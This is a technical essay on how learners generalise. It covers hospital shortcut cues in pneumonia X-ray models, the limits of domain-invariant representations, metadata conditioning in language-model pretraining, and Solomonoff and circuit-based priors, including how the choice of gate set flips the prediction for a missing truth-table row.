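Deleting the source label doesn't help if the inputs themselves reveal the source. In a well-known study of this problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from these hospitals and on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

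One network correctly identified the hospital from the image alone for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians often place a metal token in the corner of the X-ray to show left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency room, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

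Knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels also included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

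| Network trained on both hospitals, tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first figure is higher than the next two because the combined test includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, which are easy to get right by ranking Mount Sinai's images above NIH's. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

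To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia but the rate at each hospital varied. With 5% at each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on one, which reached 0.725 and 0.756, so the results do not show that pooling data from different hospitals is harmful in itself.

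A network that will only ever see patients from these two hospitals is right to use the hospital as evidence if the standard is success in practice, but it shouldn't get credit for this under the removal standard. However, deleting the hospital's name from every file would remove almost none of the information about which hospital a patient came from.

### Why hiding the source can hide the answer

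The tester could instead try to remove everything in the image that reveals the hospital. Researchers in *domain adaptation*, the study of how to transfer a learner from one setting (a domain) to another, have often tried something similar. They train a network to turn each input into an intermediate description, called a *representation*, whose distribution is the same in both domains. The rest of the network receives only the representation, so it can't distinguish the domains.

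But pneumonia is itself a clue to the hospital, because an image with pneumonia is much more likely to come from Mount Sinai than from NIH if we draw equally often from both. A representation that contains no information about the hospital must show signs of pneumonia equally often for both, so any rule based on it will diagnose pneumonia at the same rate in both. Since the true rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, the rule's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points, however clear the original images were.

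Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound that also covers representations that hide the domain only partly. Let d(Y) be the distance between the label frequencies in the two domains, and d(Z) the distance between the distributions of the representation. Both are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithms have base 2. If d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z), then

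error in domain 1 + error in domain 2 ≥ ½ · ( d(Y) − d(Z) )²

When the representation hides the domain completely, d(Z) is zero. For the two hospitals, the bound is then about 8 percentage points, much weaker than the 33 points from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. In the missing-row example, the representation is the three rows, which hide the source completely. A learner that always answers 1 gets 90% of adder exercises and 5% of alarm exercises wrong. These errors total 95 points, while the bound is 31.

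If the representation contains no information about the domain and the learner makes no errors in the first domain, its error in the second must exceed half the divergence between the two domains' label frequencies. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls methods that learn such representations while minimising the error in the first domain "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

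Zhao and colleagues give an example in which hiding an input's domain is unsafe even though label frequencies are equal in both domains. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. The correct output in both is 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 for the rest, so a single rule gets everything right. Adding 1 to every input in the first domain and subtracting 1 from every input in the second makes both domains cover the same stretch from 0 to 1, so nothing shows which domain an input came from. But the upper half now has output 1 in the first domain and 0 in the second, and the lower half has the reverse. Any rule applied to the shifted inputs is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

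Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits while hiding which dataset each image came from. The datasets contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the second dataset rose quickly and then slowly fell, even as accuracy on the first kept improving. This fits the theory, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

A gentler approach is to make images with pneumonia look alike across hospitals, and do the same for images without it, while letting the rates of pneumonia differ. Zhao and colleagues recommend work on this, but it requires knowing, in both hospitals, which images show pneumonia. Alternatively, the tester can leave the source visible but make it useless, as Zech and colleagues did by giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia. For the missing row, this would mean choosing exercises so that XOR was equally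 common among adders and alarms. A learner would then gain nothing from the heading, but it would no longer face the mix of problems that comes up in practice.

### Training with source labels and testing without them

Recent experiments test what happens when a language model has source information during training and then has to work without it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

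The model averaged 56.7% on ten standard sets of questions when tested without website names, compared with 55.7% for a model trained only on plain text. A plain-text model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with website names took a third less data. The model trained with website names scored 5.2 points higher than the plain-text model on one set of questions but 1.6 points lower on another. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per experiment, though they argue that chance variation should be small.

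The final stretch of plain text was essential. A model that saw website names throughout training averaged 50.3% when tested without them, more than five points below the ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each website name with a random string, using the same string every time that site appeared. The average was again 56.7%. The labels therefore only had to show which documents shared a source, without identifying it. Similarly, the information that the two tables on the sheet came from the same source helped the learner, even though nobody named the source.

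Supplying a source at test time also helped. With invented website names suited to each set of questions, such as www.factquizmaster.com, the average rose to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's score hardly changed. The effect is closer to that of an instruction about which kind of source to imitate. It isn't an instance of Good's theorem, because the made-up names gave no evidence about where the questions came from.

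Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* because real websites differ in too many ways to show why labels help or hurt. Each string of symbols came from one of 32 grammars, formed by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. The source label had up to five digits, each showing which set was used at one level. Half the training strings had labels. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new strings without labels and checked how often the models completed them grammatically.

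| Digits of the label shown in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When given only the first five symbols of a string, models trained with three or five digits almost never produced a grammatical string. They did better with longer openings, where the models trained with one or three digits somewhat outperformed the model trained without labels. The labels did not clearly help the model trained with all five digits at any opening length.

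Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same sum over sources that gave the 30.5%. To continue an unlabelled string, a model has to infer which grammar is probable from the opening, then predict what comes next under that grammar. Training with labels makes the second step easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. In further tests, which supported this explanation, the researchers tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. For the models trained with three or five digits, they did no better than chance after five symbols, but after 50 or 100 they did nearly as well as for the model trained without labels.

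The explanation may be incomplete. When the models were tested without labels, they all predicted the next symbol equally well on average, even near the start of a string, where their completions differed so much. If the labelled models had less information about the grammar at that point, we might expect their predictions to be worse there too. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gain on one step offsets the loss on the other, but it would be a coincidence for the two to cancel so exactly at every position.

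Both sets of experiments suggest that the removal criterion has to specify when the learner loses the source. Suppose a learner has always had headings on its exercises and answers 0 when one is missing. It gets 6.5% of exercises wrong with headings and 69.5% wrong without them, while the nearest-neighbour learner gets 30.5% wrong either way. If the headings are removed only for the test, the first learner looks much worse than the second. If it can first train on solved exercises without headings, as Gao's model could train on plain text, it can learn to answer 1 instead, and the two learners then have the same error rate.

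## A posterior that favours short descriptions

A learner with no record of past problems still needs to weight the functions that fit its examples. Kaarel's third proposal sets these weights by description length alone, so that functions with shorter descriptions get more weight before the learner sees any data. Once we fix a description language, we can calculate the best prediction for an unseen input.

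### Weighing a string by its programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded algorithmic information theory. Its basic measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the program length that Chollet wrote as H. For a string x and a universal machine U (a computer that can run any program), it is

C(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A very short program can print a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits have a program that short.

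Solomonoff turned this measure into a method of prediction. Take a machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. Feed it coin tosses instead of a program. *Solomonoff's prior* M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over the programs that print x, perhaps with more bits after it, but skips any program that only adds bits to the end of another one in the sum. A particular 20-bit program turns up about once in a million attempts, and a 40-bit one about once in a trillion. Short programs therefore supply most of the weight, although every program in the sum adds something. Lattimore and Hutter defend counting them all by arguing that no scientist would rule out a hypothesis for being slightly more complex than the simplest one. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability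 M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) to the next bit being 1, though no program can compute these values exactly.

### From strings to functions

A truth table can be written as a string by listing its outputs in order, so that OR is 0111 and XOR is 0110. A learner has to predict only outputs, so the complexity of the inputs shouldn't matter. Lattimore and Hutter therefore give the program the list of inputs and measure only how long the program must be to print the outputs. The rule "copy the last bit of the input" is simple by this measure, even if no short program could print the inputs.

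Kaarel's version uses Boolean circuits. We draw a circuit at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its size, and run it on every input, seen and unseen. If it gets any of the seen outputs wrong, we discard it. After many draws, the posterior probability that the answer on an unseen input is 1 is the fraction of the remaining circuits that output 1 there. The seen outputs are evidence about the unseen ones because the same circuit produces them all. If we drew a new circuit for each input, we could not learn anything about the unseen outputs from the seen ones.

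### Eight to one in favour of OR

Let the circuits consist of AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and NOT gates with one. To keep the sum short, count only the smallest circuit for each function, and give a function whose smallest circuit has g gates a weight of 2^(−g). OR takes one gate. XOR takes four, because it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The sixteen functions of two bits then have these weights:

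| Gates in the smallest circuit | Functions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first bit, second bit | 1 |
| 1 | AND, OR, not first bit, not second bit | 1/2 |
| 2 | always 0, always 1 and six others, such as "not both" | 1/4 |
| 4 | XOR, bits equal | 1/16 |

The three seen rows rule out every function except OR and XOR, so for the input 11

P(1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/16) = 8/9

and P(0) is 1/9. The best prediction is 1, by odds of eight to one, though a toolkit with a ready-made XOR gate would make it a tie.

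The learner gives unequal weights to two functions that fit the examples equally well, which the no-free-lunch theorem showed to be necessary. The odds were eight to one in favour of OR over XOR before the learner saw any data, and the three rows didn't change them because both functions predicted every row correctly.

### How much can the predictor lose?

We can score a probabilistic prediction by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. A learner that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a learner that is certain and right has a loss of zero. Suppose we give the circuit predictor the four rows in order and reveal the correct output after each prediction.

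| Row and correct output | Probability given to it | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 00 → 0 | 61/98 | 0.68 |
| 01 → 1 | 29/61 | 1.07 |
| 10 → 1 | 9/29 | 1.69 |
| 11 → 1, if the target is OR | 8/9 | 0.17 |
| 11 → 0, if the target is XOR | 1/9 | 3.17 |

The total is 3.61 bits for OR and 6.61 bits for XOR. The weights in the earlier table add up to 49/8, so OR's share of the weight is 4/49 and XOR's is 1/98. Each target's total in bits is exactly −log₂ of its share.

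The general guarantee has a short proof. Let w(f) be the target's share of the prior weight, and let Wₜ be the share of all the functions that agree with the target on the first t outputs. At the next step, the predictor gives the correct output a probability of Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ. Multiplying these fractions together cancels everything except the first and last terms, and W₀ is 1, so

total log loss = −log₂ Wₙ ≤ −log₂ w(f)

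The inequality holds because the target always agrees with itself. Its weight therefore remains in Wₙ, however many other functions drop out.

The proof also limits the number of mistakes. If the predictor always picks the more probable output, it makes a mistake only when the correct output had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. The total loss is at most −log₂ w(f), so the number of mistakes can't exceed that either.

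This result is strong on large problems. Suppose a circuit of 30 gates computes a target with 40 input bits. We can describe each gate in 16 bits, two for its type and seven for each of its two input wires, so the whole circuit takes fewer than 500 bits, including a few for the number of gates. A predictor that gives the target a weight of 2^(−500) or more will make at most 500 mistakes on the trillion possible inputs, whatever order they come in. With equal weights on all functions, it would do no better than chance on any new input.

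A weight of 2^(−gates) doesn't work at this scale, though. Almost every function of 40 bits needs billions of gates, so its weight is tiny, but there are so many of these functions that together they would outweigh all the simple ones. The weight has to fall with the number of bits in the description, including the wiring, not just the number of gates.

### Noisy answers and inputs in any order

Sometimes no function fits, because the same input can have different outputs on different occasions. The hypotheses are then programs that assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the predictor averages their probabilities, using the prior weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a one-line proof of the corresponding bound. If hypothesis μ has weight w(μ), the average ξ gives every sequence x at least w(μ) · μ(x), so

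−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w(μ)

On every sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most a fixed number of bits.

Solomonoff's bound is the case where μ generates the data. No predictor has a lower expected loss than μ, so the expected total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is within about K bits of the best possible, where K is the length of μ's shortest description. For example, if a source outputs 1 with a probability of 0.9, even the ideal predictor has an expected loss of 469 bits over 1,000 outputs. If the source's description takes 20 bits, the expected loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 489 bits, up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine. Over a million outputs the excess is still at most 20 bits, up to the same constant, so nearly all the predictions must be close to the correct 0.9.

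These results are about sequences, but learners usually have to predict labels for given inputs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, adapts the bound to this case. Each program reads an input and returns the probability that its label is 1. The prior gives equal weight to all bit strings of some fixed length T, which doesn't look like a preference for short programs, but it is one. If a program needs only its first L bits and ignores the rest, 2^(T−L) of the strings do the same thing, so together they have a weight of 2^(−L). When a program μ of length at most T generates the labels,

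total expected log loss ≤ C(μ) + total label entropy

where C(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and the label entropy is the loss that remains for someone who knows μ.

The proof requires no assumption about how the inputs are drawn. Bushnaq's example is a learner that trains on pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify pictures of animals indoors. The PAC guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change in this way, but Bushnaq's bound still applies, provided the same program μ produces the labels in both settings.

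### A bounded total leaves the next answer open

The bound limits only the learner's total loss. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, the bound on the total number of errors "gives no indication of when these errors may occur". If C(μ) is 500 bits and the learner has lost only 50 of them on outdoor pictures, it could still lose the other 450 once the pictures show animals indoors.

In the table of losses above, the last row contributes nearly half the total for XOR. The guarantee of 6.61 bits holds even though the predictor assigns probability 8/9 to the wrong answer for input 11.

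The bound also relies on the learner being told the correct answer after each prediction. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the target copies the first bit of a four-bit input, and the learner sees the labels of the first eight inputs in numerical order, 0000 to 0111. All eight labels are 0, so the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about all eight remaining inputs. (With only sixteen inputs, this could depend on the choice of machine, but with over a thousand, they expect that dependence to disappear for natural choices.) A learner that got feedback would soon notice its mistake, but one without feedback would repeat it on every remaining input.

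If we again assume that the inputs are i.i.d., we can get a guarantee for a single new input. Suppose the learner's total expected loss over n examples of a noiseless target is at most 500 bits, and the learner stops training just before one of these examples, picked at random. Its expected loss on that example is then at most 500/n. For n = 100,000 this is 0.005 bits, so the probability of a mistake is at most 0.5%. But this is again an average over the kinds of input seen in training.

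### Picking the simplest function that fits

Lattimore and Hutter wanted a guarantee for learners that get their examples all at once. They proved that some learner beats chance under Solomonoff's prior, but only for long truth tables in which all but a fixed number of rows are known, and they call the result "extremely weak". The proof relies on a single pattern, the table of all 1s. This table's share of the prior stays above a fixed positive amount however long the table is, so a learner that has seen only 1s does slightly better than chance by continuing to predict 1.

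Their main result is about an algorithm they call A\*. It is given all the inputs and the labels of some of them. It picks the simplest function that fits these labels and uses it to label the rest. In the missing-row example with our toolkit, it picks OR and outputs 1.

A\* works well if the target is simple and the choice of training inputs is random. Suppose we toss a biased coin for each of n inputs, so that a small share θ become training inputs. If the list of inputs is itself simple, the share of the other inputs that A\* gets wrong is at most about

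2 · K(f) / (n · θ)

where K(f) is the complexity of the target given the inputs and n · θ is the number of training examples. For a target of 500 bits and 100,000 examples, this is 1%. The full bound includes some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each, and these could add up to another percentage point.

The proof relies on the training inputs being chosen at random, because a random choice has no short description. Let g be the function that A\* picks, and suppose it disagrees with the target f on many inputs. None of these can be a training input, because f and g agree on all the training inputs. Knowing f and g therefore rules these inputs out, so describing which inputs were chosen takes fewer bits. Since g is at least as simple as f, describing both functions takes at most 2 · K(f) bits. If f and g disagreed on too many inputs, ruling those inputs out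 would save more bits than this, and the random choice would have a short description after all.

The argument fails if someone chooses the examples for a reason. For example, the first eight inputs in numerical order have a very short description, so finding a short description of them contradicts nothing. Lattimore and Hutter add that even when problems follow Solomonoff's prior, the best algorithm is unlikely to do well without good training data. The result also doesn't help with the missing row, because the bound for a table of four rows is far more than 100%.

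### Why favour short programs at all?

The log-loss guarantee holds for any prior, including those that don't favour short descriptions, but a prior can lower the bound for some targets only by raising it for others. If each of the sixteen functions has a weight of 1/16, the log-loss is one bit per row and four bits in total for every target. This is lower than the 6.61 bits for XOR under the circuit prior, but slightly higher than the 3.61 bits for OR.

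Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's predictor owes its success to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The predictor is provably reliable because it gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. One can define the same family of predictors without starting from equally probable program bits, and the link to short descriptions is then much less clear. Sterkenburg sees no clear sign that simplicity adds anything to the explanation of the predictor's success. Because the class is infinite, most hypotheses must get very little weight, but this alone doesn't determine which ones.

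*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defends a preference for short programs, starting from the familiar premise that examples alone don't favour any of the functions that fit them. Preferring a small class of functions doesn't help, because a contrived rule can belong to a small class too. In arithmetic that wraps around from 18 to 0, for example, the rules x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The first belongs to the class ax + b and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and each class contains 361 functions.

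The next premise is that past experience can't supply the missing preference either, so some preference must come before all experience. We can treat each past problem as one input to a larger function, whose output is that problem's entire truth table. Predicting the next problem is then another case of inferring an unseen output from seen ones. Evolution can't supply the preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions. A creature survives each day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. If every function is equally common at the start, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

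The third premise, which owes much to Schurz's work on meta-induction, is that we only need a predictor that isn't much worse than any other we could actually use, since no predictor can be at least as good as all others. It doesn't matter if ours loses to a program that happens to contain next year's sports results. Ebtekar and colleagues call the methods within our reach *accessible*. Which methods are accessible to someone depends on what they already have, or their *information vantage point*. For example, we can send someone the text of *Hamlet* as every word, a compressed file or a web link, but the title is enough if they already have a copy.

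They then treat the accessible methods as the short programs on a computer that can look up all this existing information, written q. A program millions of lines long is still accessible if a short command will download it. Solomonoff's prior on this computer is M^q. It measures simplicity only relative to q, by how little has to be added to the existing information.

The main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor that has code p, on any data x. Up to a constant,

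loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x)

Here I(p : x) is the number of bits by which M^q's loss on x would fall if M^q were also given p. The rival, whose code is p, can't beat M^q by more than this. For example, a program that contains the results of a hundred coin tosses may beat M^q on those tosses by about a hundred bits.

A second theorem shows that a short procedure, even a randomised one, can't be expected to produce code with much of this extra information. The last premise is that all physical processes are computable, including an engineer's design of a predictor. If so, the engineer is following a procedure that was already accessible, and can't expect to produce a predictor that does much better than M^q.

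This argument assumes less about the world than Solomonoff's bound does. That bound is useful only if a fairly short program generates the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the world may not be so simple from our perspective. Their own theorem instead assumes limits on our methods. Its conclusion is therefore weaker, since they can be sure only that no realistic alternative will do much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately.

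Even this is too weak to favour an answer for the missing row. "Answer 0" and "answer 1" are both very short programs, so both are accessible. A predictor that gives each answer a probability of 1/2 loses one bit whichever is right, only one more than the better program. The circuit predictor loses 0.17 bits more than the better program for OR and 3.17 more for XOR. The constant in the theorem could easily be larger than any of these differences. The argument supports M^q over long stretches of data, but not odds of eight to one on a single row.

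The theorem also applies only to the log loss. For learners that must predict 0 or 1 and are scored by their number of mistakes, Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence in which each bit is the one to which M^q assigns the lower probability. M^q gets every prediction wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. The limit on mistakes for deterministic targets doesn't apply, because no program can generate this sequence, even with access to q. They consider such a sequence unnatural and suspect that one can prove a version of the theorem that allows for it, but they haven't done so.

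### Does the posterior make a definition unnecessary?

Kaarel hoped that relating another learner to the circuit predictor could replace a definition, and this partly works. Suppose the learner gives every possible list of answers at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the circuit predictor gives it. The learner's total log loss is then at most k bits higher than the circuit predictor's, so for any target f it is at most −log₂ w(f) + k. This bound doesn't require choosing a distribution over inputs or a mix of problems.

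A looser resemblance might not be enough, because two learners that agree on 99.9% of the inputs drawn from some distribution can still disagree on 11. To claim that a learner behaves roughly like the circuit predictor, we also have to say which inputs count and how much, and this brings back the problems with risk.

The explanation also requires the circuit predictor to predict well. On the adder and alarm exercises it always answers 1, so it is wrong 30.5% of the time overall and 90% of the time on adders. If generalising well only meant agreeing with the circuit predictor, a learner that got 90% of the adder exercises wrong would count as generalising better than one that got 90% right.

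That is less absurd than it sounds, because nothing in the three rows indicates that the exercise is about adders. Ebtekar and colleagues propose using M^q to tell whether such mistakes come from the available information or the algorithm. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake after the same training, the available information is at fault, and if it would not, a better algorithm might help. On this view, a learner generalises well if it avoids the mistakes that the ideal predictor would avoid. This standard is reasonable, but it is still a definition of good generalisation and needs defending like the others.

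It also depends on what information the ideal predictor is given. If q includes a hundred solved adder exercises, M^q may well favour XOR for the next one, whereas the circuit predictor, which is given only the three rows, favours OR. We therefore have to decide which past exercises belong in q, much as the tester had to decide how much information about a problem's origin to remove.

The posterior also depends on how the predictor uses past exercises. Ebtekar and colleagues compare a predictor that treats its whole past as one long sequence with one that starts afresh on each problem but can look up the past. After a long enough run of 0s, the first becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. The second gives 1 at least some fixed probability, however long the run, because its guarantee has to hold for the new problem by itself. Continuing the sequence gives a better bound on the total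 loss, while starting afresh gives a better bound for each problem. Which posterior to use therefore depends on whether good generalisation means doing well across all problems in total or on the current one.

If a neural network matched the circuit predictor on every truth table, the match would explain why the network succeeds when the target is OR and fails when it is XOR. To explain why the network does well on the problems people actually give it, one would also have to show that those problems tend to have short descriptions.

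## How the answer depends on the description language

The odds of eight to one in favour of OR came from circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Suppose we use XOR and AND gates instead and change nothing else. XOR now takes one gate. OR takes three, because

a OR b = (a XOR b) XOR (a AND b)

A function whose smallest circuit has g gates still gets a weight of 2^(−g), so XOR has a weight of 1/2 and OR has a weight of 1/8. For the input 11, this gives

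P(1) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5

and P(0) is 4/5. The best prediction is now 0, although the learner has seen the same three rows and weights circuits by the same rule.

The new toolkit is no more contrived than the old one, because in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, XOR is addition and AND is multiplication. (XOR and AND gates alone can't build a function that outputs 1 for the input 00. Adding a wire that always carries a 1 fixes this without shortening the circuit for OR or XOR.) Other toolkits, such as one with only NAND gates, give other odds. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can build any circuit.

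| Gates available | Gates for OR | Gates for XOR | P(1) for the input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 1 | 4 | 8/9 |
| NAND | 3 | 4 | 2/3 |
| AND, OR, NOT, XOR | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR, AND | 3 | 1 | 1/5 |

Kaarel suggests choosing whichever reasonable toolkit best fits the rest of the argument, which is meant to connect circuits to neural networks. That may be a good way to look for an explanation of how networks behave, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know the fourth row, because the choice of toolkit already decides the answer.

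### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is a theorem about programs. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c

where C_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, measured on U. The proof uses the fact that V can imitate U. Some fixed string s acts as a translator: when V reads s followed by any program p, it does what U would do with p alone. If p is the shortest program for x on U, then s followed by p prints x on V, so C_V(x) is at most C_U(x) plus the length of s. The same argument with the machines swapped gives a bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. It doesn't depend on x, because the same translator works for every program.

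The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine can affect prediction loss. Adding the c-bit translator to any program that prints x on U gives a program that prints x on V, so V's prior gives x at least 2^(−c) times the probability that U's prior gives it. On any sequence, V's predictor therefore has a total log loss at most c bits higher than U's. If c is 1,000, the excess over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

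The theorem guarantees much less when there are only a few examples. An allowance of 1,000 bits lets a predictor give the correct answer a probability of 2^(−1000) on the one row we care about. Reversing a prediction takes far fewer bits. Switching from AND, OR and NOT to XOR and AND changed the odds on OR from eight to one in favour to four to one against, which is a factor of 32, or five bits. A translator between two programming languages is usually much longer than that.

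Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the two complexities per bit converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. For example, we can modify an ordinary universal machine so that it prints 0110, the truth table of XOR, unless its program starts with twenty 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the program as usual. The modified machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with twenty 1s added to the front. But it makes XOR at least a million times as probable as OR.

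The theorem doesn't even apply to gate counts. To translate a circuit into another set of gate types, we replace each gate with a few gates of the new kind, so the number of extra gates grows with the circuit. The XOR of 40 bits takes 39 XOR gates, but 156 gates if we build each XOR from AND, OR and NOT. The theorem applies only to languages in which we can write a translator once and reuse it, and we can't do that with a bare list of gates. We could apply it to programs that print circuits, but then we would be measuring the length of the programs instead of counting gates.

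### Looking for a natural machine

A machine with the table of XOR built into it looks rigged, and defenders of the prior would like a principled reason to exclude it. Müller tries to find one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. His example of a rigged machine prints a particular string of a million random bits if its program is a single 0, and imitates an ordinary machine if the program starts with 1. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the rigged one.

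Müller's idea is that rigged machines are hard to imitate. The rigged machine needs only a single 1 to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of the string to imitate the rigged one. This suggests letting machines imitate each other at random. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one, and each further bit may change it again. If only one of the two possible bits would leave it universal, that bit is always chosen. If this random walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines should come up often and rigged ones rarely. We could then average the priors of all the machines, weighted by these frequencies.

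The walk doesn't settle into stable frequencies. Müller shows this by constructing an infinite series of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the series. Once the walk enters this series, it has a positive chance of never leaving. He compares these machines to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

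Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. For any set that works, there is an equally good one whose machines produce the same outputs under different names. For instance, swapping the names 0110 (XOR) and 0111 (OR) turns a machine that favours OR into one that favours XOR.

Müller argues that this ambiguity will defeat every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. His argument works best against methods that treat output strings as interchangeable labels. Someone could still prefer a machine for another reason, such as how easy it is to build from physical parts, but that depends on which parts are available. Sterkenburg accepts that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but says that they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

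Ebtekar and colleagues avoid the search by measuring simplicity relative to the information someone already has. This gives a reason to use one machine rather than another, but it also means that two people with different information may give different answers for the missing row without either making a mistake.

### Circuits or programs?

Even with the machine and the set of gates fixed, a learner that prefers short programs can choose different functions from one that prefers small circuits. A function with a small circuit always has a short program, which lists the gates and adds a fixed routine for evaluating them. But a function with a short program may still need a large circuit, because a program can repeat its steps for a very long time, while a circuit uses each gate only once per input.

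A function of 20 bits has a truth table with 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit of up to 20,000 gates, 32 bits are enough to describe each gate, two for its type and 15 for each of its two inputs. There are therefore at most about 2^640,000 of these circuits, so most functions of 20 bits need more than 20,000 gates. A program could go through the truth tables in numerical order, compare each with every circuit of up to 20,000 gates, and print the first table that none of them produces. No real computer could finish running this program, but it would fit on a page or two, and the function it prints has no circuit of 20,000 gates or fewer.

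Suppose a short program can specify one function, but computing that function takes a circuit of more than 10,000 gates. A second function needs only 10,000 gates, but they are connected in a way that no short program could reproduce. The circuit prior gives more weight to the second function, while the program prior gives more weight to the first.

Each prior has advantages. On any target, the program prior's total loss exceeds the circuit prior's by at most a constant, because a fixed program can carry out the circuit prior's calculations. The circuit prior can lose hundreds of thousands of bits more than the program prior on a function like the one above. But circuits always finish, so we can in principle calculate the circuit prior exactly by trying every circuit. Functions that take so long to compute may also never be the target.

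Kaarel's comment doesn't mention running time. Kaarel uses circuits only because Boolean functions are convenient and because the planned comparison with neural networks seems to need circuits. A network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on each input, as a circuit does. The comparison requires showing that choosing uniformly among all circuits up to some size is much like favouring small ones. The corresponding result holds for programs of a fixed length, as in Bushnaq's prior, but Kaarel doesn't know how to get it for circuits, and suspects it may hold only up to a certain maximum size or only for some types of circuit. None of this is a reason to expect the functions we meet to have small circuits.

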